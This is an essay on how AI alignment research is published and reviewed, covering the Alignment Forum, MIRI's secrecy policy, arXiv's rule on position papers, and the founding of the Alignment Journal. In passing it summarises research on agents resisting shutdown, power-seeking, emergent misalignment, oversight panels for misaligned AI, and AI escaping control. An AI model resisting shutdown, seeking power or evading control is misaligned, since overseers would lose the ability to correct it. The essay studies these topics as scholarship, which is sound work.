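In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit behind the statement on extinction, paid a group of philosophers to work on AI risk for several months. *Philosophical Studies*, a well-regarded journal, then ran a special issue on AI safety. Its guest editors were Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, one of those philosophers, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director.

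Two of the issue's articles were by former fellows, and neither depends on experiments. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley used theorems from decision theory to explain why it is hard to design a capable agent that lets people switch it off. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow questioned the common argument that almost any goal would lead an intelligent agent to seek power. That argument is one of the main reasons for expecting a takeover, so the issue was not limited to people who shared the center's worries.

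A special issue on AI safety changes how a journal selects papers. Nobody can reject a paper on AI safety as out of scope, and guest editors who work in the field know whom to ask for a review. The call for papers encourages people to write on the subject who might not otherwise have done so. The guest editors also want to fill the issue, and in this case one of them ran the organisation that had funded some of the likely authors. Referees may have been as strict as usual, but an acceptance here is weaker evidence of the journal's ordinary attitude than an acceptance in a regular issue, for much the same reasons as with AAAI's alignment track.

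### Hostility, a preference for data or a change of mind

This record doesn't fit a general hostility to alignment research, but editors might still dislike arguments that AI could kill everyone. Neither of the *Nature* papers makes that argument. Betley and colleagues discuss what their finding means for companies that fine-tune models and for attackers who might tamper with training data.

For the same reason, *Nature*'s editors may not have changed their minds. The editorial called for "serious discussion about actual risks", and a commercial model that recommends hiring a hitman is an actual risk. The dates are also weak evidence of a change, because nobody had found emergent misalignment before 2025, so *Nature* couldn't have published it in 2023. *Science* has different editors, so its 2024 articles are no evidence that *Nature*'s editors had changed their minds.

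A preference for data better explains what these journals published. *Nature* published experiments on existing models as research, while *Science* published the arguments about extinction as policy commentary. The lists of accepted conference papers show a similar pattern. But the preference isn't absolute. *Science* published an argument by Cohen and colleagues that testing would fail to reveal the danger, and *Philosophical Studies* published pure theory, as philosophy journals usually do.

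Fame may matter more for arguments than for experiments. Some of the best-known people in computer science signed the *Science* articles, and their reputations may have helped, as Charles Jones's may have helped his paper in economics. Jan Betley, by contrast, worked at Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, and one of his co-authors listed no affiliation. Four articles are too few to establish this, especially since three people signed both *Science* articles and three others, including Betley, signed both *Nature* papers.

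A theoretical research paper by less famous authors on extinction would better test how *Nature* and *Science* treat the subject. Growiec and Prettner wrote one, but Growiec doesn't say whether they submitted it to either journal.

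## Alignment research that is never sent to a journal

Alignment researchers have published a good deal of their work without submitting it to journals, so journals have had no chance to accept or reject it. Much of it is on the Alignment Forum, a website that the LessWrong team opened in 2018. Some critics think alignment researchers keep to themselves to avoid outside criticism.

### How the Alignment Forum works

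Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, but only members can post or comment directly. According to the forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, it had about 50 to 100 members, from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. Non-members can post on LessWrong, which shares the forum's database, and a member or an administrator may then promote the post to the forum. Since August 2021 non-members have also been able to submit posts to the forum for review, which can take a few days.

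Administrators usually invite people to become members only after several existing members have become excited about their work, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. The process could be quite informal. One administrator recalled going through old applications before an event and approving three or four people.

The founders deliberately chose a forum over a journal or conference. They wrote that they might have invested in one of those two decades earlier, but that a website could offer "immediate publication" and let many readers rate a post, which they regarded as a kind of peer review. They hoped the field would develop good standards this way. Not everyone was satisfied with a forum, and an alignment journal was proposed in 2021.

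Votes and comments on a forum post are a looser check than a referee's report. A referee has agreed to read the paper, but nobody has to read a post, and people can vote for one after skimming it. A post without comments may be sound, or it may not have interested anyone. But the comments are public, so readers can judge whether a criticism was fair, which they can't do with the reports from Growiec's referees.

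One researcher told the forum's team that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the forum, and warned that a membership system so dependent on trust could look like an old boys' club. An administrator replied that members are more like a journal's editors than its authors, and that anyone can post on LessWrong and get comments there.

The team had considered this researcher for membership and decided against it for the time being. An administrator of the forum admitted that the team might tend to overlook research on how models work internally. He explained that the team had missed much of this research because it is much easier to publish in computer science journals than agent foundations is. He therefore thought existing journals were a poor outlet for the theoretical work in agent foundations, though he gave no examples of rejected papers.

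### Posts and preprints in 2022

The best-known count of the field's output, *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith et al., 2022), covers 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, about three posts for every paper. Many of the posts were short, and most had one author or a small team.

Part of that gap came from how they found the papers. They had extended an older collection by hand and noticed that the number of arXiv papers in it dropped sharply after 2019. They suspected they were missing recent work, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's main AI section. It picked out another 4,621 papers. With those included, arXiv had more alignment papers than the forum had posts, and the two were growing about equally fast.

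However, given one alignment paper and one of the other AI papers that alignment papers cite, the classifier would rank the alignment paper higher only about 75% of the time. Many of the 4,621 may therefore have been ordinary AI research, and the true ratio in 2022 could have been above or below one.

Kirchner and colleagues used software to sort the posts and papers into five groups by their text. Theoretical research, including work on the foundations of alignment, human values and governance, tended to appear on the forum, and applied research on arXiv. This fits what the forum's first users had asked for. In a survey of 34 people invited to test it, new theoretical research got the highest average rating, slightly ahead of machine learning experiments.

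The foundations group was the largest, with 988 items, 154 of them by Stuart Armstrong. Silva and Oduro found only 37 papers on agent foundations in six years of conference programmes. The categories aren't identical and the periods differ, but theorists were clearly writing far more than conferences published.

These numbers are out of date. Kirchner and colleagues finished their count before ChatGPT came out, and the big conferences now publish several times as many safety papers each year.

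### Why authors don't submit

Speed is the most obvious reason not to submit to a journal. A single round of journal review can take months, while a post on LessWrong appears immediately. AI changes so quickly that a result may be out of date before the referees have read it.

The forum also has the readers that many authors want. Research on how an ideal agent should reason about its own future decisions may have only a few dozen potential readers, and in 2018 most of them had just joined the forum. A journal article would have reached few of them sooner, and the author would first have had to explain the basics to referees.

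Researchers at universities put up with this because journal articles help them get jobs and tenure. Employees of nonprofits and AI companies usually have less to gain. Academics in AI may also need journals less than they used to. A scholar quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* argued that arXiv is taking over some of the role of journals and conferences, so a complete paper there can itself confer status. Researchers outside universities can still publish in journals, as Jan Betley's nonprofit did in *Nature*.

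Authors may also withhold their work because they think it is dangerous. An insight into how to build a controllable AI could help someone build a more powerful one. MIRI went further than most by keeping its research secret by default.

### MIRI's decision not to publish

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, announced in November 2018 that most of the institute's results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety (*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*).

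MIRI aimed for what Soares called deconfusion, or learning to think about a subject such as optimisation without talking nonsense. He used two comparisons to explain why sharing the results might be risky. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer instead of a single number. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory helped researchers invent neural networks that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though the theory can't do this by itself. Soares thought MIRI's ideas might resemble either one, and that it could take years to find out which.

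He also reported that some researchers had been avoiding whole lines of thought because they hadn't yet worked out whether the results would be safe to share. When MIRI held retreats at which everyone agreed to keep the discussion private, these researchers said they could think more freely.

Most of his other reasons had nothing to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and writing for outsiders took time. He didn't think half-finished ideas would help others much, and he noted that machine learning researchers weren't using the theories MIRI had already published, such as functional decision theory.

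Soares added in a footnote that he knew of no AI journal or conference for a paper whose main result was that its authors were a little less confused than before. He wrote that such results are hard to make look impressive because they usually sound obvious once someone has stated them. He apologised for his own academic papers, which he thought had done a bad job of explaining what he had been confused about. His complaint was that this kind of result doesn't suit the existing venues, and he didn't accuse any editor of disliking the subject of AI risk.

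Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism from outside. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, who thought the policy useful if only because others could learn from its consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less.

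The consequences are hard to judge from outside. MIRI repeated in its *2018 in review* (2019) that the policy covered its research overall. It still did some work for outside readers, and *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted Levinstein and Soares's paper a year after the announcement. In 2018 Soares had written that none of his colleagues expected the new research to die soon. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, he and Yudkowsky felt that their alignment research had failed, and the institute turned to policy and public outreach, which it had said in the 2018 post was not its job.

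Nobody knows whether referees would have liked the unpublished work, or whether outside criticism would have revealed its problems sooner. But MIRI's policy shows that some alignment research was missing from journals because MIRI chose not to publish it.

### How missing submissions look like rejections

Suppose researchers write 100 papers on interpretability and 100 equally good ones on agent foundations, but submit 80 of the first and 8 of the second to a conference. If the conference accepts a quarter of the submissions on each topic, it will publish 20 papers on interpretability and 2 on agent foundations, a tenfold gap even though it favors neither topic.

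Acceptance rates solve this problem, but they can be misleading if theorists submit only the papers they think reviewers will like. Those papers may do well even at a conference that would reject most of the papers the theorists held back. A normal acceptance rate for agent foundations would then hide a real bias.

When alignment researchers don't submit their work, they can also make later rejections more likely. Conferences recruit many of their reviewers from their authors, so a subject with few submissions has few qualified reviewers. A theorist who does submit may then get a report from a reviewer in another field who didn't understand the paper, and colleagues who hear about it may post their own work on an online forum instead.

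A survey could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could take a random sample of substantial forum posts and ask each author whether they had submitted a version anywhere and what happened, or why they hadn't. If most said they had never considered it, the low count of published papers would be weak evidence of bias. If many had given up after several rejections, Growiec's experience would look more typical.

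### The charge that the field avoids criticism

Researchers who publish on their own website avoid bad referees but also miss out on the scrutiny of good ones. The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, people worried about existential risk from AI got rid of academia's drawbacks and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

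Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this ecosystem in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. An epistemic culture is the habits and institutions by which a community decides what it knows. The researchers traced how effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the study of existential risk and AI safety came to share one community. They described four ways its ideas develop and spread: online community-building (including forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might get career advice from the community, learn its ideas on a forum and then compete for its prizes.

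The study is descriptive, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities, such as researchers on AI's present harms, in any depth. So it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Economists, for example, also train their students, run their own journals and give each other prizes. The origin of an idea also doesn't settle whether it is true. The forum's administrators had answered a similar charge by arguing that most academic discussion happens in closed settings, and that the forum had made their field's discussions more public. The researcher who had complained about access replied that being able to read a discussion is different from being able to join it.

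In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a paper of theirs was the most emotionally draining they had ever written, and that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of it. The paper criticised the study of existential risk for lacking a rigorous method and for depending too much on what they called the techno-utopian approach. They released the 28th version, after more than 20 people had reviewed it. They had picked about half of these reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical.

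According to Cremer and Kemp, some of the people who objected, often senior scholars, tried to stop them from publishing, fearing that criticism of leading figures in effective altruism would offend the movement's funders. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified. They also thought that reviewers had demanded far more evidence from them than from authors with orthodox views, and that the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

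This is almost the same complaint as Growiec's, with the sides reversed, and it has similar weaknesses. Cremer and Kemp didn't name the people who had pressured them or publish the reviews. Their claim about the best predictor is based on their impression of some 20 readers, many of whom they had chosen for their doubts. Still, they took a risk by going public, and Mahoney's experiment makes it plausible that people who care about existential risk would be harder on a paper attacking their approach.

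William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied the same week. He was sorry that Cremer and Kemp had gone through this and worried about funding, and he offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. Other readers praised the offer. Some earlier reviewers had rejected the criticism itself, telling them that the community already welcomed dissent and that no techno-utopian approach dominated it. MacAskill's offer is evidence that at least one influential person wanted critics to speak up, but a junior researcher could reasonably have wondered whether other funders felt the same.

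### A small test of independent checking

If the field avoided scrutiny, one would expect few outsiders to check its results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for signs of such checks in a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Four were about training models with human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None of the papers referred to an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

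With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common. But one person coded all the papers, and a study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is in progress.

A more serious problem with the measure is that a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself, because nobody has had time to do one. Betley and colleagues' results on emergent misalignment would have scored zero on this test when first posted, yet other teams reproduced the effect within months. Checking each paper two years later would be fairer. The pilot also has no comparison group, and papers on image recognition might do no better.

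Peer review wouldn't fill this gap anyway, since referees rarely rerun experiments. The pilot did find that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, which authors trying to avoid all criticism would be unlikely to do.

### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

Until recently, authors could post almost any serious manuscript on arXiv without sending it to a journal. In October 2025, arXiv's *Attention Authors* (2025) announced a stricter practice for computer science. Review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers "must now be accepted at a journal or a conference" and pass peer review before authors submit them to arXiv. The Decoder reported that authors must provide proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

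arXiv was responding to a flood of such papers, many of them written with AI. Officially the rule wasn't new, because reviews and position papers had never been among the types of content that arXiv accepts, and moderators had let them in at their discretion. Research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology. It is easy to read the rule too broadly. 404 Media had to correct an article that made it look as if arXiv had stopped taking all computer science papers still under review.

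arXiv's rule could affect AI risk more than most subjects, although it doesn't mention it. An experiment on a deceptive model is plainly research, but an essay arguing that competition will push companies to hand control to AI looks more like a position paper. Its author now has to get it through peer review before posting it on arXiv. That could be difficult, since the first NeurIPS track for position papers accepted about 8% of submissions.

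Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated which subjects stood to lose the most by having a language model classify about 138,000 computer science papers from 2020 to 2025 from their titles and abstracts. The model classed 49.2% of the papers in arXiv's section on computers and society as reviews or position papers, compared with 15.8% in the AI section, 5.7% in machine learning and 2.4% in computer vision. Kirchner and colleagues had found that most alignment papers on arXiv were in the AI section. The share of alignment papers at risk may therefore be closer to a sixth than to a half, though position papers may be more common in alignment than in AI generally.

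Elazar and Antoniak also found that 59.7% of papers under the heading "Safety Research" were reviews or position papers, the highest share of any topic. This figure doesn't establish the rule's effect on AI safety, because the heading comes from OpenAlex, a general catalogue of research in every discipline, and they don't show that it corresponds to AI safety.

All these percentages are upper limits, because authors can still post a review or position paper once a journal or conference has accepted it. They are also projections from papers already on arXiv. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on the papers that moderators had rejected but didn't get it. So there is no evidence yet that the rule has kept any particular paper on AI risk off arXiv, or that it has affected this subject more than others.

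Elazar and Antoniak doubt that the rule will save moderators much work. They estimated that in 2025 AI had written 43.3% of computer science reviews and position papers (about 4,800) and 23.3% of other papers (about 26,800).

A different objection comes from *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper about what happens when AI helps to write, review and summarise research. It argues that arXiv's requirement "imports the very filter" of the peer review that it relies on. In its model, some authors simply repeat what an AI tells them, while careful authors work out the answer for themselves and are right with probability q. Reviewers accept every paper that agrees with the AI but only a share r of those that disagree. When the AI is wrong, the correct view still wins a majority of the published papers as long as the share of authors who repeat the AI is below

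1 − 1/(q × (1 + r))

Suppose careful authors are right 90% of the time. If a preprint server accepts every paper, r is 1, and the correct view prevails as long as fewer than 44% of authors repeat the AI. If reviewers accept half of the dissenting papers, that limit falls to 26%. If they accept fewer than about 11%, the correct view loses even when every author is careful.

The same arithmetic applies to any opinion that reviewers share, including a belief that talk of human extinction is unscientific. If reviewers do believe this, arXiv's rule extends the effect to position papers that authors could previously post there without a referee's approval. If they don't, the rule mostly takes up authors' time. Authors can still post the same essay on the Alignment Forum or a personal website the day they finish it, though fewer people outside the field will come across it there.

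## Paid review and a new journal for alignment research

Researchers who distrust the referees at existing journals can start their own venue and recruit referees who know the field. Alignment researchers debated for years whether to do this. The most ambitious attempt so far, the Alignment Journal, opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026. Unlike most journals, it pays its referees.

### The 2021 proposal

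In a 2021 Alignment Forum post, a researcher proposed a Journal of AI Alignment. The researcher argued that some alignment research was hard to get accepted at machine learning conferences, and that authors who only posted it on arXiv or the forum rarely got deep feedback. The editors would be one person from each big alignment organisation and some independent researchers. The journal would publish the reviews alongside the papers, and nobody would be anonymous, since people in such a small field recognise each other's work. Authors would have to explain how their paper helped to align AI, and say in a separate document whether publishing it could be dangerous.

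Several commenters thought this was a bad idea, at least for the time being. A journal certifies work, and that only helps an author if other people respect the journal. One commenter expected a new one to rank no higher than *Futures*, which later turned away Growiec and Prettner's paper. The same commenter thought the established venues were becoming friendlier, because they had published about ten safety papers in the past year and the authors would review the next batch. Papers like *AI Safety via Debate* were still very hard to publish, the commenter admitted, and authors felt pressure to write something more conventional. (Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, two of that paper's three authors, now advise the Alignment Journal.)

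Others worried that a separate journal would isolate alignment further from the rest of AI research and do little for academic careers. One commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI risk often pick a subject because academia neglects it, so once the subject is respectable enough for a prestigious journal, they move on to something else. Another, who had published in physics, doubted that peer review improves papers at all, and said the only useful thing a referee had ever told them was that an equation contained a typo.

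The proposer replied that computer scientists build their careers on conference papers, so a journal could publish extended versions of those without hurting anyone's job prospects. Commenters also suggested cheaper alternatives, such as a textbook, a journal that simply endorses papers on arXiv, or a grant to pay reviewers.

The commenter who had stressed prestige thought the balance might shift in one and a half to three years, if conferences were rejecting a lot of great papers and enough professors at top universities worked on alignment. The second condition looks closer to being met now, but nobody can check the first because conferences don't publish acceptance rates by subject. The complaint about existing venues was that the work didn't fit them and that few referees understood it. Neither the proposal nor these objections blamed editors' attitudes to AI risk.

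### Paid evaluation without a journal

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research that is already public and publishes their reports and numerical ratings, but it doesn't accept or reject the work. According to its EA Forum entry, it focuses on quantitative work in economics, policy and social science that is relevant to global priorities, and its founder, David Reinstein, obtained a first grant in early 2022. A revised version of the entry also lists $565,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023.

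An author in Growiec's position might find the Unjournal attractive. The economics of extinction is close to its usual subjects, and an author can have a paper evaluated there and still submit it to a journal. If a review were only four short sentences long, everyone could see that. But even a glowing evaluation isn't a publication, and hiring committees mostly count publications.

In The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (April 2026), the organisers considered doing more on AI, including a faster, lighter track for AI governance and coverage of technical safety that wouldn't duplicate the Alignment Journal. They also discussed whether to go ahead with evaluating a blog post, a format few journals would send to referees. In the post, "How Well Does RL Scale?", the philosopher Toby Ord infers from published charts how inefficient a common way of training models is.

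### The ODYSSEY trial

The Alignment Journal's managers first tried out some of its methods on a conference. ILIAD is a series of meetings on the mathematics of alignment, and its organisers publish reviewed proceedings to bridge the gap between the Alignment Forum and academia. The first issue had nine workshop papers, according to the call for submissions to the second (ILIAD, 2025). The second issue accompanied ODYSSEY, a conference held in Berkeley in August 2025.

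ODYSSEY offered referees $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one referee could earn another $100 by writing a public account of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, which the organisers called a "reviewer abstract" and the Alignment Journal now calls a review summary. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper and $300 per review, plus the $100, the cost was about $850 a paper.

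For comparison, the journal *Biology Open* pays reviewers £220 per manuscript if they deliver a good review within a set time, according to The Company of Biologists' *Fast and fair peer review*.

The trial doesn't show whether the money improved the reviews. By April 2026 the organisers hadn't yet paid the referees or asked what they thought of the scheme. They had noticed that the first reports came in promptly and that replies after the conference were slow, but the conference deadline may explain this just as well as the payments do.

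The summaries are easier to judge, because the Alignment Journal reprinted three of them. Daniel Herrmann wrote one on a paper by Abram Demski. Demski studied when an agent that follows updateless decision theory, a relative of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, would want to rewrite itself. He also set out formal conditions for a "fair" decision problem, a notion central to much of Schwarz's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares. Herrmann thought a shared definition of fairness could help the field compare decision theories. But he warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic". He also cautioned that the framework is less useful for judging between rival theories, because Demski built it to prove things about one of them.

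A referee who thought like Schwarz could have used the same points to argue for rejection, but here they appeared publicly alongside an accepted paper. The organisers had expected authors and referees to argue over the wording of these summaries, but there was very little conflict.

### What the founders think is wrong with existing venues

The founders of the Alignment Journal think traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it, and suffer from "slowness, expense, and conservatism", faults they see in journals generally. They don't accuse anyone of prejudice against AI risk. They think machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in what models can do over long-term understanding, and rely on rushed reviewers who have little reason to try hard. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't count as formal publications. Forums are fast, but only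 the most popular posts get expert scrutiny.

"Conservatism" could include a distaste for talk of extinction, but the founders never say so. Most of their remedies are for unqualified or unmotivated referees. If editors reject papers because the subject frightens them, paying referees better at a new journal won't change those editors' minds, though the journal would give authors another place to submit.

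The founders chose a journal over a conference so they could publish continuously and use referees from neighbouring fields as well as from among the authors.

### What a referee earns

In April 2026 the founders proposed a formula for paying referees. The base fee would be $100 plus $20 a page, leaving out appendices. An excellent review would earn double that. A referee would get $100 for every week before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the review summary. For a 20-page paper, this works out as follows:

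| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base fee ($100 + 20 × $20) | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for excellence | none | $500 |
| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Review summary | none | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

A paper with one referee of each kind would cost $2,100 to review, or $2,700 with a third referee at the standard rate. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so reviewing would add 1.5% to 6%.

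The formula rewards quality more than speed on long papers, but the difference shrinks as papers get shorter. For a 20-page paper, an excellent review earns an extra $500 and finishing two weeks early earns an extra $200. For a five-page paper, the base fee is $200 and each of these is worth $200, so a referee in a hurry could reasonably decide to skim. An excellent review of a 60-page paper would cost $2,600 before any bonus, more than the $2,000 maximum the founders expected to pay, which gives editors on a budget a reason to prefer short papers. The founders accept this up to a point, because long papers take more of a referee's time.

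They also worry that payment could drive out goodwill. They cite a well-known case in which Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for arriving late and more parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Referees might also suspect that an editor pays more for favourable reviews. Some referees, including many government scientists and foreign students on education visas, can't take the money, so the journal would let referees give it to a charity instead.

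The founders had called the formula a starting point that they might change or scrap. In October the Alignment Journal confirmed on its homepage that it pays reviewers, "with a bonus for being early", but gave no rates. The $600 and $1,500 are therefore examples from a proposal and may not be what referees now receive.

### Who reviews a paper, and what readers find out

Once a manuscript passes the editor's first check, it appears on the journal's homepage, and any researcher can volunteer to review it. Under the April plan, people could also nominate someone else. The editor still decides who is qualified, and usually invites at most one referee suggested by the authors. *SciPost Physics* already lists its papers under review and invites reports from anyone in the field.

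This should help with the shortage of qualified referees, because editors can find specialists they don't already know. Volunteers aren't a random sample, though. A paper on AI takeover may attract the author's friends and people who find the subject ridiculous. The founders think this is no worse than letting authors suggest referees, which many journals do.

The plan for confidentiality was tentative in April. Referees would know who the authors were, because the founders think preprints and language models have made it hopeless to conceal authors' identities. Authors wouldn't know the referees' names during the review. If the journal accepted the paper, it would publish the review summary and normally name the referees. Authors who found the summary unacceptable could withdraw the paper.

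Authors could publish the whole exchange after a rejection if they thought the review was unfair. The referees would stay anonymous but could post their own comments elsewhere. Under these rules, Growiec could have released his two reviews in full, so readers wouldn't have to rely on the lines he chose to quote. The founders admit that a referee could still get a good paper rejected without being identified.

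If a paper on the public list is never published, anyone can infer that the journal rejected it or its authors withdrew it. The founders discuss this mainly as a drawback, and some authors may not want to risk it. But outsiders will also eventually be able to use the list to work out each subject's acceptance rate among papers that reached referees. The list doesn't include desk rejections, so on its own it couldn't reveal a case like Growiec and Prettner's.

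### Who runs the journal and who pays for it

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. Together they cover machine learning, mathematics, theoretical neuroscience and philosophy, and at least five have university posts. Lazar also edits the new Oxford series on the philosophy of AI. A senior editor usually recruits an "action editor" to handle each paper, and the full board deals with appeals.

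The seven advisers are Scott Aaronson, Paul Christiano, Vince Conitzer, Marcus Hutter, Geoffrey Irving, Victoria Krakovna and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in mathematics this year. They give strategic advice and don't normally handle papers. An adviser can also agree to act as ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors.

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run the Alignment Journal as its managing editors. In September, the journal thanked the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, for paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had also supported the Unjournal, gave money too. NTT Research, the American research arm of a Japanese telecommunications company, provides in-kind support, and Riedel works there as a physicist. The journal charges authors nothing. It belongs for now to the nonprofit Principles of Intelligence,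 and the founders expect to make it independent later.

### The first submissions

Early in 2026, the founders of *The Alignment Journal* hoped to take initial submissions in April at the earliest. They began inviting selected authors in September. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on 22 October that anyone could submit. The homepage that day listed four papers under review and none accepted. These needed nine referees in total, and three had signed up.

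*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* is a good example of what the editors want. It studies a panel of AI systems that must approve another AI's actions when none of the panel is trustworthy. Suppose a person cares equally about money and free time, and the panel has two AIs, one that cares only about the person's money and one that cares only about their free time. If both must approve an action, and each approves only when the action serves its own goal better than a safe default would, the person can't end up worse off than under the default. The paper proves exactly when this works, including for panels that let an action through despite some disapprovals.

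*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* examines when an AI could pass a test of its values and still cause a catastrophe by pursuing slightly wrong values too hard. *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* covers more than twenty methods for controlling AI that could escape and take over "all human infrastructure", and focuses on where those methods fail. The fourth paper, *General Agents Contain World Models*, extends a theorem about what a capable agent must know about its surroundings.

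Two of the four papers are therefore openly about catastrophe, and the editors sent them on for review. This isn't surprising, because the journal's stated aim is to help make superintelligent AI safe. Given that aim, its editors can't call the subject out of scope, as *Futures* did. With so few papers and no decisions, it is too early to say whether its referees are fairer or faster than those at other journals.

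### Which rejected authors it would help

The editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Examples include a theorem, a formal framework, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They welcome negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the authors can explain. A paper must be correct, improve our understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

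They plan to reject several kinds of paper at the desk:

- benchmark and dataset papers
- interpretability results without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- training methods judged mainly by their performance
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- tests of what models can do, or tend to do, with no theoretical or conceptual advance
- position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
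- surveys without deep synthesis

For now they are also unlikely to review work on AI governance, ethics or the effects of AI on society.

This is almost the reverse of what the conferences accept. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted, and a typical paper on any of these subjects would struggle to get into the journal. Agent foundations makes up only 1.7%, but it is one of the subjects the editors especially want. The journal would therefore help theorists, who have the fewest places to publish. It would not help researchers who write about governance and forecasting, which the conferences also rarely publish.

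A version of *Functional Decision Theory* would fit the journal's scope well. When the founders announced the journal, one reader said that Yudkowsky's earlier paper on decision theory was the sort of thing they would submit. Kosoy was once a research associate at MIRI, so at least one editor knows this work firsthand. The authors would still have to satisfy referees on many of Schwarz's complaints. The editors require serious caveats to appear prominently, for instance in the abstract, and the paper's lack of any account of impossible suppositions is a serious caveat.

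The journal would also suit papers whose main result is that the researchers are less confused. Soares said no AI journal or conference existed for such work, but he also had other reasons for keeping MIRI's work private, which the journal wouldn't have removed.

Growiec and Prettner's model is a worse fit. It is formal theory, but it is about how much risk society should accept, and AI enters it mainly as a set of probabilities. An editor could turn down a similar paper because it doesn't deepen our understanding of AI, or because it is too close to governance. That would be another desk rejection for scope, this time by editors who take the risk of extinction seriously.

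Even the experiments on emergent misalignment might have had trouble getting into this journal. The editors invite "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", but they turn away tests of how models tend to behave without an accompanying theory. *Nature*'s Referee 2 complained that Betley and colleagues didn't explain why the effect occurs. An editor at this journal could have made the same complaint without being hostile to alignment research.

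The new journal probably doesn't help someone whose essay argues that competition will push companies to hand over control to AI. An editor will want a strong conceptual contribution, and most position papers don't have one. Authors must normally post a preprint before submitting, and arXiv's new rule on position papers could have made that a barrier. But the editors make an exception for types of paper that the appropriate preprint server doesn't allow.

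The founders have a reason to be this strict. When a reader asked whether they would publish speculative philosophy, they answered that a new journal in a technical field takes a risk if it also publishes work judged by less objective standards, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt it early on. Growiec had said that journal editors "prefer to play it safe", and a new journal may have more reason to do so than an old one because it still has to build a reputation.

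### Insiders as referees

If alignment researchers run a journal for each other, its referees could be too lenient. The field is small, the referees know who the authors are, and many of them will depend on the same funders. Aaronson, one of the advisers, co-wrote a paper in the ODYSSEY proceedings, which isn't improper but shows how few people are available. Cremer and Kemp's experience suggests that insiders may also be harder on a paper that attacks their approach.

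The founders hope to reduce both risks by recruiting referees from neighbouring disciplines. Software that suggests referees usually relies on who cites whom, so it tends to miss people outside the field. The founders are building a tool that uses language models to find experts who work on the same problem under a different name. They also want the review summaries to name the reviewers, so that referees are publicly accountable if they approve a friend's bad paper.

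These are sensible measures, but most depend on the editors. An editor picks the referees and, under the April formula, could double their fee. A referee who wants more work therefore has some reason to write what the editor wants to read. The founders list this kind of favouritism as a risk, and in April they had not yet settled on a conflict-of-interest policy. The ombudsman comes from the advisory board, which is separate from the editors, but its members are not really outsiders.

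The journal considers refutations, which will help. A philosopher who found a flaw in the argument that AI will seek power could submit a paper about it here, as Gallow did to *Philosophical Studies*. But a critic who thinks the whole field asks the wrong questions would more likely write the kind of essay that the editors reject without review. The founders also said early in 2026 that they had no plans to publish replications of experiments, so at first the journal won't do much about the lack of outside checks that Navaie found.

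### Funders and AI companies

The founders acknowledged from the start that their funders would influence how the journal develops. The funders don't decide on papers, but funding is guaranteed for only the first year, and people who want more may avoid annoying those who provide it. The founders said they hoped for a broad group of donors like arXiv's, and expected a respected journal to find plenty of them.

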